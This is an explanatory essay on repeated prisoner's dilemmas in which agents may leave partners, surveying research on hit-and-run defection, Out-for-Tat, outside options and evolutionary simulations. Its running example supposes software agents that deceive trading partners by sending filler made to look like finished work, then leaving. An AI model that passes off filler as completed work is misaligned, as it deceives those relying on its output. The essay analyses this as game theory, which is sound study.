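# Costly engagement and the option to leave in repeated interactions between autonomous agents

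## Repeated games in which either side can leave

In a repeated game, agents face the same choice many times, and the payoffs in each round depend on what all of them do. In the textbook version, two agents stay together until chance separates them. A smaller literature lets each agent decide after every round whether to stay with its partner or leave and deal with someone else. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara (2008), in *Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had in mind workers who shirk, quit and find an employer who doesn't know they shirked, and borrowers who default and move to another city. Berker and Conitzer (2024), in *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts*, add AI agents such as trading bots, which may be able to hide their identities more easily than people can. Researchers disagree about how the option to leave affects cooperation.

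### A single exchange

Suppose two software agents work for different companies. One is good at translation and bad with spreadsheets, and the other is the reverse, so they trade tasks. In each round, each agent does one job for the other. It can work carefully (cooperate) or send back filler that looks finished (defect), and it sees the other's work only after handing over its own. Each agent gets 3 if both work carefully and 1 if both send filler. If only one sends filler, it gets 5, because it receives careful work and saves its own computing time, while the other gets 0.

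| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent that sends filler earns 5 if the other agent works carefully and 1 if the other also sends filler. An agent that works carefully earns 3 and 0 in the same two cases. Sending filler earns more either way, so two agents that both reason like this end up with 1 each when they could have had 3, which is the prisoner's dilemma. Let g be the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, c the payoff for mutual cooperation, d for mutual defection and l for being defected on, with g > c > d > l. Researchers often add the condition that 2c > g + l (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*). It holds here because 6 > 5, so two agents that took turns defecting on each other would average only 2.5 a round.

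Trade in general has this structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes a version in which two people each own a cap and would prefer the other's. If each person values their own cap at 1 and the other cap at 3, each ends up with 3 if they trade and 1 if both refuse. Someone who accepts the other cap and keeps their own has 4. Raising that 4 to 5 gives the payoffs in the table.

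### The same partner every round

In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this kind one hundred times in a row. The mathematician John Nash sent them a few sentences of comments on their draft, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits with several ideas that later became standard, including the distinction between games with and without a known last round. In a known last round, defecting can't affect later play, so both agents defect. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. If play instead has a fixed chance of stopping after each round, the agents have no known last round to reason back from.

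Let r be the continuation probability, the chance that a partnership both sides want to keep survives to the next round. It also measures how much future payoffs count now. A payoff of 3 is worth 3r now if it comes in the next round and 3r² if it comes in the round after that.

Nash described the strategy now known as grim trigger as well: cooperate until the partner defects once, then defect for good. Suppose both trading agents follow it. An agent that keeps working carefully can expect

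3 + 3r + 3r² + … = 3 / (1 − r).

An agent that sends filler now gets 5, and after that 1 in every round, because its partner never works carefully again:

5 + r + r² + … = 5 + r / (1 − r).

In letters, cooperation is at least as good as defection when c / (1 − r) ≥ g + rd / (1 − r). Multiplying both sides by 1 − r and rearranging gives

r ≥ (g − c) / (g − d) = (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

The same result follows from comparing gains and losses. An agent that defects gains 2 once and loses 2 in each later round of the partnership. At r = 0.5 the agents can expect one later round on average, so the gain and loss balance. At r = 0.8 they can expect four, so an agent that defects would lose 8 to gain 2.

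The threat is also credible. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) note in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that grim trigger remains an equilibrium after a defection, because if each side expects the other to defect from then on, neither does better by cooperating. A fixed partner cannot threaten anything worse, since an agent can always secure 1 a round by defecting. So below 0.5, no strategy keeps two self-interested agents cooperating in every round.

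Above 0.5, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed, because two agents that always defect are also in equilibrium. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 experimental papers with 2,415 subjects and estimated how often people cooperate in the first round when the payoffs give a threshold of one third under the formula above. By the fifteenth repeated game, the estimate was about 20% at a continuation probability of 0.105, 50% at 0.5 and 81% at 0.895, so about half of the players still defected in the first round at 0.5, which is well above the threshold.

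### Adding the choice to stay or leave

Now put the two trading agents on a marketplace with many others, where each can drop its counterparty. The learning agents in *Learning partner selection rules that sustain cooperation* (2024) are in nearly this position: each knows only the last action of its current opponent, and at any step it can end the interaction and meet another available agent at random. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara give the order of moves within a round:

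1. The two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect.
2. Each agent observes what the other did.
3. Each agent chooses, again at the same time, to keep the partnership or to end it.
4. If both choose to keep it, the partnership survives with probability r. Otherwise the agents go to the matching pool, which is everyone without a partner, and start the next round with someone drawn at random.

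In their model, each agent survives to the next round with probability δ. The partnership continues only if both survive, so r = δ². If δ is 0.9, r is 0.81.

Either agent can end the partnership without the other's consent, so the fixed-partner result no longer holds. The threat in grim trigger is a long run of payoffs of 1, which deters only an agent that will stay to receive them. On the marketplace, the translating agent can send filler in step 1 and end the partnership in step 3, before its partner can respond. It can do this to one partner after another, a pattern known as hit-and-run. Berker and Conitzer conclude more generally that ending the partnership is the heaviest possible punishment, since a partner facing anything worse would leave.

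In these models, a new partner knows nothing about an agent's past. Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2024) make this assumption in *Repeated games with partner choice* to study the effect of partner choice without that of reputation. An agent's strategy therefore starts over with each partner. It consists of a rule for how to act and a rule for whether to stay.

At one extreme, every agent always stays, and they play a repeated game with fixed partners. At the other, every agent always switches, so each round is a one-off dilemma with a stranger. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) compares both with rules that depend on what the agents did, including Out-for-Tat, under which an agent stays with a cooperator and leaves a defector.

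When an agent may leave also matters. Berker and Conitzer study pairs that follow an agreed sequence of actions and separate only when one agent deviates from it. Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker (2025), in *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts*, let either agent leave after any round, even without a breach. In their example, two agents on a tightrope must move in the same direction, or both lose 100. Moving one way gives 1 to the first agent and nothing to the second, and moving the other way does the opposite. If only a breach can end the partnership, any plan of matching moves is stable, because an agent that deviates loses 100. If agents may leave at will, the one that gains in the first round takes its 1, leaves, and starts again with someone else. Agents that trade tasks would have the same problem if one side's jobs all came early and the other side's came late.

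### Three things called exit

Authors use "exit", "leaving" and "opting out" for at least three different moves, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

An agent may leave for a fixed outside option. For example, the translating agent could stop trading and do its own spreadsheets badly, for a payoff of w in every later round. If w is between 1 and 3, a defector can leave and get w per round, whereas a fixed partner would have held it to 1. The condition for cooperation then becomes r ≥ (g − c) / (g − w). With w = 2 the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.67, and as w approaches 3 the threshold approaches 1. A better outside option therefore makes cooperation harder to sustain, by an amount that anyone can calculate in advance.

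Returning to the matching pool has no such fixed value, because the payoff depends on how the other agents treat newcomers. If they all defect immediately, the pool is worth 1 a round. If they all open with cooperation, an agent that defects and moves to a new partner every round collects 5 a round. The mix of agents in the pool also depends on who has left whom. Graser and colleagues point out that the pool is not a random sample of the population, since it also contains the agents whose partnerships have broken down. Most of the argument about leaving concerns this kind of exit.

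Sitting out a round differs from leaving because the same two agents can face each other again in the next round. In the optional prisoner's dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, each agent can cooperate, defect or sit out, and if either sits out, both receive a payoff between d and c. If this payoff is 2, an agent facing a defector earns 2 by sitting out and 1 by defecting. Defection is therefore no longer the best reply to every move, and mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium.

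Some models combine a payoff for leaving with a return to the pool. In *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, an agent that opts out receives a payoff lower than that of mutual defection and then gets a new partner.

### Giving weight to a choice to stay

In the four-step round above, choosing to keep the partnership requires no sacrifice, no outsider sees the choice, and the agent can reverse it one round later. The choice is also of little use within the pair. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara note that partners see each other's choice but play again only if both chose to stay, so their later behaviour cannot depend on differences in that choice.

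An agent can give the choice more weight by paying for it. The marketplace might change the payoffs by charging both sides a fee at the start of every partnership, or by holding a deposit that they lose if one of them deliberately ends it. Showing the choice to others doesn't change the current round's payoffs, but it changes what the next partner knows. For example, the spreadsheet agent could learn from a public log that its new counterparty had dropped forty others that month. An agent can also bind itself in advance by giving up the option to leave or to defect. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe players who take turns giving up options, each checking that the other has done so before taking the next step. They think this may suit AI agents, because developers can commit code that blocks certain strategies.

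Agents can also promise to stay. Such a promise is cheap talk, a message that costs nothing and binds no one. If the spreadsheet agent tells a new partner that it intends to stay, an agent that intends to leave after one round can send the same message. A costly signal is a visible act whose cost makes it worthwhile for one kind of agent and not for another. If adapting to a partner's file formats costs 6 and is useless with anyone else, an agent that then earns 3 in each of five rounds gains 9 overall, while an agent that takes 5 and leaves loses 1.

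There are four main views on what keeps agents cooperating when they can leave. The first is that the freedom to leave undermines cooperation, because a defector can escape the punishment that would have deterred it and start again with a partner who doesn't know what it did. The second is that the option to leave is enough to sustain cooperation, because cooperators who leave defectors and stay with one another will keep most of the benefits of cooperation among themselves. The third is that entering a new partnership must require a sacrifice, such as a fee, a signal of serious intent or a trust-building phase of poor opening rounds, so that starting over is never attractive. The fourth is that none of these mechanisms is enough without records that follow an agent from partner to partner, or agreements that it cannot leave.

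## The case that freedom to leave weakens cooperation

Punishment within a partnership works only if the punished agent stays. At r = 0.8, defecting on a fixed partner gains an agent 2 but loses it 8 in later rounds. An agent that returns to the matching pool right after defecting skips those rounds, so it loses only the difference in value between its old partnership and its next one, which is zero if the next partner cooperates from the start.

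Leaving is also a weak response to defection. Suppose one agent always defects but never chooses to leave, and all the others open with cooperation. If the others stay and defect back, its partnerships last five rounds on average at r = 0.8. It earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the rest, an average of 1.8 a round. If the others leave after it defects, it meets a new cooperator every round and earns 5 each time. Graser and colleagues compare two strategies that differ in this way, although both defect once before they begin to cooperate. As long as permanent defectors are rare, they earn more against the strategy that leaves, because they can then exploit someone else.

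### Why everyone cannot cooperate in the first round

Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara prove by contradiction that in their model no equilibrium has every agent cooperating in the first round with each new partner.

1. One agent switches to hit-and-run.
2. Its partner cooperates, because everyone does in the first round, so the agent earns g.
3. Its next partner knows nothing about this and cooperates too. The agent earns g again, and so on for as long as it lives. No strategy can average more than g, since g is the highest payoff in the game.
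4. All the other agents earn c in the first round of each partnership, so they average less than g. Any of them would gain by switching to hit-and-run, which contradicts the assumption that they were in equilibrium.

The proof does not use the continuation probability, so the result holds however patient the agents are. Patience matters with a fixed partner, but here the hit-and-run agent is ahead in every round and never has to trade a gain now for a loss later.

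The rules for later rounds don't matter either, since a hit-and-run agent leaves after the first. This is why the best-known strategies for repeated games fail. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. An agent playing tit-for-tat would answer a defection by defecting in the second round, but by then the defector has left, and the agent starts over by cooperating with a new partner. Grim trigger fails for the same reason.

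In a small community, agents might punish a defector indirectly. A cheated agent could start defecting on everyone it met, its victims could do the same, and the defection would eventually reach the original defector. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara note that this cannot work in their model because it has a continuum of agents, so many that one defection never comes back to affect the agent responsible.

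The result implies that some agents must defect in the first round in any equilibrium, but it doesn't rule out cooperation later in a partnership. A follow-up paper, *Diverse Behavior Patterns in a Symmetric Society with Voluntary Partnerships* (Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, 2016), describes a continuum of stable populations in which many partnerships eventually reach long-term cooperation.

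### When every agent plays hit-and-run

Universal hit-and-run, in which every agent defects and then leaves, is an equilibrium. Every partnership lasts one round, and an agent that cooperated in that round would earn 0 instead of 1, so no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone.

A population of hit-and-run agents is not evolutionarily stable, however. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara call a population stable if a small group of newcomers with a different strategy can never earn more than the residents. Late cooperators can earn more. They defect in the first round, stay if both sides defected, and cooperate from the second round on for as long as the partner does. Against a hit-and-run agent, a late cooperator earns 1 and loses its partner, so it does no worse than the residents. When two late cooperators meet, they earn 1 in the first round and 3 in every round after that, an average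 of 2.6 at r = 0.8. Late cooperators therefore do better than the residents even if they meet each other only once in a thousand partnerships. They lose nothing by staying, because any partner still there in the second round must be another late cooperator.

Agents that always defect but stay with partners who also defect are harder to displace. A late cooperator that meets one will cooperate in the second round, earn 0 where it could have had 1, and then lose its partner. For a small group of late cooperators, these losses outweigh the rare successes, and Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara report that a population of these defectors is stable by their definition. Graser and colleagues point out that hit-and-run earns exactly as much in this population as defecting and staying, so it can become common by chance, and late cooperators can then invade. This can happen at any continuation probability,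 whereas the corresponding route out of universal defection with fixed partners requires r to be large enough.

The freedom to leave need not trap a population in defection. But late cooperators succeed only because they defect against each new partner before cooperating. If they all cooperated immediately, agents could again gain by defecting and then leaving.

### Leaving for a fixed payoff

The argument also applies to an agent that leaves for a fixed outside option. The threshold for this case comes from the same comparison as the one for a fixed partner, except that a defector gets w in every later round instead of d. Cooperation is at least as good when

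c / (1 − r) ≥ g + rw / (1 − r).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − r gives c ≥ (1 − r)g + rw, and rearranging gives

r ≥ (g − c) / (g − w) = 2 / (5 − w).

The gain from defecting is still 2, but the loss in each later round is now only 3 − w.

| Outside option w | Loss per later round | Later rounds needed to offset the gain | Lowest r that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
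| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.9 | 0.1 | 20 | 0.95 |

Fujiwara-Greve and Yasuda (2009) prove in *Cooperation in Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Outside Options* that no other strategy lowers this threshold for cooperation in every round, because an agent that has just defected can always take w, and its partner can't impose anything worse. If both agents can leave and their outside options differ, the better one sets the threshold. An outside option below 1 has no effect, because even mutual defection yields more. One above 3 rules out lasting cooperation.

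Khodarinova and Webb, in *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context*, use the same four payoffs in a model of evolution, where strategies that earn more become more common, and find the same threshold. But they conclude that an outside option between 1 and 3 can help cooperation, because it makes universal defection unstable too. With w = 2 and r above 0.5, an agent that cooperates once with a defector earns nothing that round, but can then leave for 2 a round and do better than defectors that stay together for 1 a round. They also find that cooperators and defectors can coexist in a stable mixture below the threshold. At w = 2.5 and r = 0.75, where the threshold is 0.8, a population can settle at 87.5% conditional cooperators and 12.5% defectors, with about 77% of agents in cooperating pairs.

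This depends on defectors behaving oddly: they stay with one another for 1 a round when they could leave for 2.5. Khodarinova and Webb call the strategy "rather pathological". If defectors left after one round, they would get 2.5 a round from then on, which is worth 7.5 at r = 0.75. Against a conditional cooperator, a defector would then get 12.5 in total and another conditional cooperator would get 12. Against a defector, another defector would get 8.5 and a conditional cooperator would get 7.5. Defecting and leaving would be better in both cases, and the mixture would collapse. Fujiwara-Greve and Yasuda show that defecting and leaving at once is an equilibrium for every w between d and c, however patient the agents are.

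### Certain and random outside options

So far the outside option has had the same value in every round. Fujiwara-Greve and Yasuda also let the value vary at random, and find that this can make cooperation easier than a fixed value with the same mean does.

Suppose the translating agent receives a new offer at the end of each round. With a chance of 10% the offer pays 6.5 a round from then on, and otherwise it pays 1.5, so the mean is still 2. The agent can accept the offer or stay and wait for the next one. Take r = 0.6, which is below the threshold of 0.67 for a certain option of 2. With the certain option, cooperating is worth 7.5 in total and defecting and leaving is worth 8, so the agent defects. With random offers it has these choices:

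- Cooperate until the good offer comes, which is worth about 8.6.
- Defect and then wait for the good offer while both sides send filler, which is worth about 8.3.
- Defect and take whatever offer comes first, which is worth 8.

Cooperating is now best because the good offer is worth waiting for, and the agent would rather wait in a partnership that yields 3 a round than in one that yields 1. When the option was guaranteed, the agent had nothing to wait for, so it could defect, leave immediately and avoid the bad rounds.

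If an agent waits for the same good offer whether or not its partner cooperates, it is equally likely to receive the offer in both cases, so the offer's size doesn't affect the comparison. The interaction is then an ordinary repeated game that tends to end sooner, because it continues only if chance doesn't end it and the good offer doesn't arrive. If r is the probability that chance doesn't end the game and p is the probability that the good offer arrives, cooperation requires (1 − p)r ≥ 0.5. When p is 0.1, r must be at least about 0.56.

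This works only if the good offer is rare and better than cooperation. For a mean of 2 and the payoffs used here, Fujiwara-Greve and Yasuda's condition requires p below 0.25. The table applies their results to several offers with that mean.

| Offers at the end of each round | Lowest r that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|
| Always 2 | 0.67 |
| 6.5 with a chance of 10%, otherwise 1.5 | 0.56 |
| 2.8 or 1.2, equally likely | 0.80 |
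| 3.5 or 0.5, equally likely | None |

An agent in a cooperative partnership already earns 3, so it never accepts an offer of 2.8. A defector can wait for that offer, so in the third case the variation only makes defection more attractive. In the last case the agent leaves after half of all rounds, which makes the partnership too short to be worth protecting at any r below 1. In the second case the threshold would rise to about 0.62 if both agents drew such offers independently, because either might then leave.

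Cooperation also depends on agents not knowing when a good offer will come. Suppose r is 0.8 and the translating agent knows that after round ten it can leave for an offer worth 2.8 a round. In round ten it can expect 15 from continuing to cooperate and 16.2 from defecting and leaving. Its partner can work this out too, so both defect in round ten, and cooperation unravels back to the first round, as it does when agents know which round is the last.

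Even the most favourable random option leaves the threshold for cooperation above the 0.5 required in the ordinary repeated game, where neither agent can leave. Fujiwara-Greve and Yasuda conclude that outside options of any form make cooperation harder in their model, though an uncertain option is sometimes less harmful than a certain one.

### What the argument assumes

The condition for a fixed outside option also covers a return to the matching pool, with w as the payoff per round from starting again. If all the other agents cooperate from the start, an agent that defects once and then behaves well earns 3 a round after leaving. Putting w = 3 into the condition above gives r ≥ 1, so no partnership that might end can sustain cooperation. More generally, cooperation requires that starting again pays no more than

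(c − (1 − r)g) / r

a round, which is 2.5 at r = 0.8. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara derive the same limit for the pool. The case against the freedom to leave is therefore only as strong as the assumptions that keep the value of starting again above this limit.

One assumption behind this argument is that either agent can end the partnership without the other's consent. If both had to agree, a defector's partner could refuse and keep defecting. Fujiwara-Greve and Yasuda point out that any outcome of the ordinary repeated game would then be possible again.

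The argument also depends on strangers having no visible record. An agent may be in the pool because it is new, because its partner died, because it defected and its partner left, or because it left after its partner defected. In the basic model, other agents cannot tell these cases apart, so an agent that cheats and leaves is treated the same as the partner it cheated. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara expect better outcomes if agents can distinguish even some of these cases, which a visible record would allow.

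Rematching must also be fast. In an extension of their model, an agent in the pool fails to find a partner with probability u and spends the round alone. Suppose it earns 0 in that round. A hit-and-run agent searches every round and averages 5(1 − u), while an agent that cooperates searches only when it is new, after its partner dies, or after an unsuccessful search. At r = 0.8, both strategies average 2.5 a round when u is 0.5. When u is higher, agents can cooperate from the first round without making hit-and-run worthwhile. Economists use the same reasoning to explain why the risk of unemployment deters workers from shirking. But a failure rate of one half is high, and an online marketplace that made it easy to find a new partner would remove most of this deterrent.

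Finally, the argument assumes that an agent can start a new partnership without a fee and earn 3 as early as the first round. A starting fee, or a few opening rounds without cooperation, would most reduce the payoff of an agent that starts a new partnership every round.

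## The case that leaving defectors is enough

A hit-and-run defector earns 5 a round only while its new partners cooperate. If agents stay with partners who cooperate and leave those who defect, cooperators pair up and stop returning to the matching pool, while defectors return after every round. A defector in the pool then mostly meets other defectors. On this view, leaving punishes defectors enough without a fee, a record or an agreement.

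In *Leave and let leave*, Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo (2014) find essentially this rule in three earlier papers: Schuessler (1989), on exit threats under anonymity; Hayashi (1993), who called it Out-for-Tat; and Aktipis (2004), who called it Walk Away. Graser and colleagues add Vanberg and Congleton's *Rationality, Morality, and Exit* (1992) to the early work on games with an option to leave. According to Izquierdo and colleagues, most studies of the rule ran computer contests in which it did well against a chosen set of rivals, such as adapted versions of tit-for-tat. Their own 2010 model let agents both leave and change how they acted towards a partner they kept, so they could not use it to isolate the effect of leaving.

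Their 2014 model isolates the effect of leaving. Each agent either always cooperates or always defects, and can respond to its partner's behavior only by staying or leaving. They call this response conditional dissociation.

### How defectors fill the pool

Suppose half of a large population always cooperates and follows Out-for-Tat, and the other half plays hit-and-run. If r is 0.9, two cooperators stay together for 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 rounds on average, and every other pair lasts one round.

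When cooperators and defectors have equal shares of the population, cooperators make up only about 24% of the pool. Of 1,000 new pairs drawn at random from such a pool, about 58 consist of two cooperators, 365 are mixed and 577 consist of two defectors. The cooperating pairs last ten times as long as the others, so at any moment the population contains about as many cooperating pairs as defecting pairs, as equal shares require.

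If a is the cooperators' share of the pool, the average payoffs per round are

cooperator: 3 × 10a / (10a + 1 − a) = 2.28

defector: 5a + 1 × (1 − a) = 1.96.

Cooperators earn more because they spend 76% of their rounds with other cooperators, while defectors spend only 24% of theirs with cooperators. This assortment arises even though the pool pairs agents at random. If every pair split up after each round, both groups would meet cooperators half the time, and cooperators would earn 1.5 and defectors 3.

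The same calculation for other population shares gives:

| Cooperators in the population | Cooperators in the pool | Cooperator's payoff per round | Defector's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.8% | 0.85 | 1.15 |
| 10.7% | 6.9% | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| 50% | 24.0% | 2.28 | 1.96 |
| 75.8% | 40.3% | 2.61 | 2.61 |
| 95% | 71.8% | 2.89 | 3.87 |

Suppose the group that earns more increases its share of the population. If cooperators start below 10.7%, they meet too many defectors before they find one another, and they die out. Between 10.7% and 75.8%, their share rises. Above 75.8% it falls, because the pool contains enough cooperators to make hit-and-run profitable. A population that starts above 10.7% therefore settles at about 76% cooperators, with two thirds of all agents in cooperating pairs. This fits the earlier result that no equilibrium has everyone cooperating in the first round.

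At the stable mix, defectors are 24% of the population but 60% of the pool. Izquierdo and colleagues compare this to Gresham's law, under which people spend worn banknotes and keep good ones, so most notes in circulation are worn.

Established partners also do better by cooperating than by defecting and returning to the pool. By the formula given earlier, cooperation at r = 0.9 requires that starting again yield no more than 2.78 a round, and in the stable mix it yields 2.61.

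### How long partnerships must last

The result depends heavily on r. With these payoffs, Izquierdo and colleagues' formula gives a minimum r of about 0.83, at which an average cooperating pair plays about six rounds.

| r | Share cooperators need to start growing | Share at which they stop | Defectors in the pool at that point | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | None is enough | – | – | – |
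| 0.85 | 22.5% | 56.4% | 68% | 2.27 |
| 0.90 | 10.7% | 75.8% | 60% | 2.61 |
| 0.95 | 4.4% | 89.1% | 54% | 2.83 |
| 0.99 | 0.8% | 98.0% | 51% | 2.97 |

At r = 0.8, hit-and-run earns more than cooperation whatever the mix of strategies in the population, even though fixed partners can cooperate at any r above 0.5. So in this model, leaving deters defection less than grim trigger does between fixed partners. As r approaches 1, nearly everyone cooperates, but about half the agents in the pool looking for new partners are still defectors, which makes starting again unattractive.

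These figures assume that the population is very large, that the pool settles before the population shares change much, that agents see each other's actions without error, and that every agent in the pool finds a partner at once. Slower rematching helps the cooperators, as it did in Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara's model. Izquierdo and colleagues find that cooperation can survive with shorter lifetimes when each unpaired agent has only a 50% chance of finding a partner in a given round and earns the mutual-defection payoff while it waits.

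### Whether cooperation can get started

At r = 0.9, a population of defectors would need a sudden influx of almost 11% cooperators to reach a stable mix. To see whether this can happen, Izquierdo and colleagues simulated 400 agents with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. They allowed all eight combinations of three choices: cooperate or defect, stay with or leave a cooperator, and stay with or leave a defector. When an agent died, a newborn replaced it. One newborn in twenty took a strategy at random, and the rest copied one, with successful strategies more likely to be copied.

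Cooperation nearly disappeared when the average lifetime was 5 rounds and became common when it was 50, whatever strategy the population began with. At 20 rounds, the population could switch back and forth between a cooperative state and a defecting one. About 68% of pairs cooperated in the cooperative state, compared with 86% in the theory without random newborns.

One run with long lifetimes began with agents that cooperate and never leave. They were quickly invaded by defectors that stay with cooperators and leave other defectors, because the cooperators let them defect indefinitely. But the victims earned so little that they died out, leaving the defectors no one to exploit. Out-for-Tat cooperators then took over, since they lost at most one round to each defector and kept every cooperator they met. Defectors also do better by staying with cooperators and leaving defectors, so the distinguishing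 feature of the successful cooperators is that no partner can exploit them twice.

Agents have to decide whether to leave based on what their partner did. Izquierdo and colleagues note that cooperation fails completely if agents never leave or always leave, since neither rule separates cooperators from defectors.

Leaving defectors is better at maintaining cooperation than at producing it from nothing, which depends heavily on random newborns. When one in twenty newborns is random, a lifetime of about 38 rounds is enough for a large population to reach cooperation from any starting point. The required lifetime rises to about 182 rounds when one in a hundred is random, and to more than 1,000 when one in a thousand is. Once cooperation is established, it can survive with a lifetime of only 8 or 9 rounds in all three cases.

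The 76% mix also depends on limiting agents to only eight strategies. Suppose a few late cooperators, which open with one defection, enter the stable mix at r = 0.9. They earn 5 from an Out-for-Tat cooperator, which then leaves, and 1 from a hit-and-run agent, exactly as a defector would. But when they meet each other they average 2.8 a round, more than the 2.61 everyone else earns, so they can replace the defectors. Izquierdo and colleagues acknowledge this, and prove that when partnerships can last long enough and agents may use any strategy, every mix can be upset by some sequence of newcomers. The same problem affects repeated games with fixed partners, so it doesn't count against leaving in particular.

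### A much larger set of strategies

Graser and colleagues remove most of that restriction. In their simulations each strategy is a finite automaton, a simple machine with a finite number of internal states. In each state the agent cooperates, defects or leaves, and the partner's last action determines the next state. With enough states, an automaton can approximate any strategy as closely as desired. Random changes add states, delete them or redirect the links between them, and automata that earn more are copied more often.

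The researchers ran a population of 100 agents twice for each set of conditions, with and without the option to leave. Cooperating reduced an agent's payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by b. The researchers varied b from 1 to 6 and the continuation probability from 0.01 to 0.95. On average, cooperation was 42% higher when agents could leave, and it was never lower under any combination they tried.

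The 42% is a relative increase, and Graser and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact number. The increase would have been larger if they had stopped at b = 5 and smaller if they had continued to b = 7. Their payoffs also exclude the trading example, because they assume that an agent gains the same amount by defecting whatever its partner does. In the example, it gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. The direction of the result is more informative than its size. Across a wide range of conditions, the benefit of getting away from defectors outweighed the harm from defectors getting away.

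Populations cooperated more when agents could leave, partly because they escaped universal defection sooner. No strategy stays in place permanently in either version. Cooperation repeatedly collapses and recovers, so a population that spends less time in each collapse cooperates more on average.

This supports the view that agents don't need fees or records, but it doesn't show that they can trust strangers immediately. The automata were free to defect in the opening rounds, and the cooperative equilibria that Graser and colleagues analyse all begin with defection. Leaving seems to be enough for cooperation within partnerships, provided that agents can also learn to start cautiously.

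### Leaving compared with defecting back

The two strategies that Graser and colleagues compare both defect once before cooperating, and then either leave a defector or defect back. Defecting back is better while permanent defectors are rare, for the reason given earlier. When they are common, leaving is better, because it saves cooperators from spending long partnerships with them. With the payoffs of the trading example and r = 0.9, the trade-off works out as follows:

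| Response to a defection | Share needed to gain on permanent defectors | Share at which the gain stops |
|---|---|---|
| Leave | 1.2% | 99.8% |
| Defect back | 5.9% | 100% |

Agents that leave defectors can start to spread from a much smaller group than agents that defect back, but they never quite eliminate the defectors. Agents that defect back can do so if they start with a large enough group.

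When both kinds of cooperator live in the same population, an agent that has found a permanent defector can stay or leave. If it stays and defects, it gets a payoff of 1 a round. If it leaves and finds a cooperative partner, it can expect nine rounds at 3 after the opening one, a gain of 18 over staying. If it finds another permanent defector, it wastes one act of cooperation and loses 0.9 on average, because the second round might not happen. Leaving is therefore better unless permanent defectors outnumber the others in the pool by more than 20 to 1.

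With so many defectors around, both kinds of cooperator already earn less than permanent defectors. At exactly 20 to 1, each kind of cooperator earns 1 a round, and permanent defectors earn more because their partners sometimes cooperate. Graser and colleagues prove more generally that, for their payoffs, agents that punish by leaving do better than those that punish by defecting wherever cooperation succeeds.

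Leaving also protects a population against gradually losing its ability to punish defectors. If everyone cooperates, agents that can't punish earn as much as anyone else, and they can multiply by chance until defectors exploit them. When new strategies appear rarely, this happens equally easily under either form of punishment. When they appear more often, defectors tend to arrive while some agents still punish. Agents that leave then end up mostly with each other, while those that can't punish stay with defectors and die out faster. In a simulation with 40 agents, Graser and colleagues found that raising the rate of new strategies increased the time spent in the equilibrium where agents punish by leaving, up to the point where random change outweighed selection.

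### Sitting out for a fixed payoff

In all these models, an agent that leaves goes back to the pool, and the pool becomes less attractive as defectors fill it. In other evolutionary models, agents can sit out for a fixed payoff. Sitting out protects them from defectors but doesn't help them find cooperators.

Suppose agents meet each partner only once and can get 1.5 by staying out. Defection spreads, as in any one-off dilemma. When almost everyone defects, taking part yields 1 and staying out yields 1.5, so agents stop taking part. They all end up with 1.5, half the payoff for mutual cooperation. *Exit rights open complex pathways to cooperation* (Shen, Jusup and colleagues, 2020) reaches this conclusion for a population in which anyone can meet anyone. Agents stop taking part even if the payoff for exit is tiny, as long as it exceeds the payoff for mutual defection.

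When interactions repeat, exit still makes defection unattractive, but agents also have a reason to return, because they can cooperate with those who cooperated before and get a higher payoff than they would by exiting. A reputation that other agents can see has the same effect. In the model, mutual cooperation yields a payoff of 1, while mutual defection yields 0, as does staying when the partner exits. Cooperators can spread if their initial share of the population is above the exit payoff, so if that payoff is 0.2, they must start at more than 20%. Shen and colleagues conclude that exit supports cooperation only alongside another mechanism that makes cooperation possible.

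*Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Cooperation in Public Goods Games* (Hauert and colleagues, 2002) describes how the option to sit out can also support cooperation in larger groups. In a public goods game, participants choose whether to contribute to a common pot, and the game multiplies the total and divides it equally among them. Suppose the multiplier is 3. In a group of five, an agent gets back 0.6 for every 1 it contributes, so it is better off contributing nothing. If three of the five sit out, each of the remaining two gets back 1.5 for every 1 it contributes, so contributing leaves it better off.

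This can produce a cycle. Small groups make cooperation profitable, which attracts more participants. As groups grow, defection becomes profitable and the pot shrinks. Agents then prefer to sit out, and groups become small again. *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games* (Chen, Zhou and Wang, 2022) explains that the mechanism needs a multiplier of at least 2, because a group can't have fewer than two members. With a lower multiplier, everyone in a large population ends up sitting out. Two agents trading tasks are already the smallest possible group, so sitting out can't restore cooperation between them by making the group smaller.

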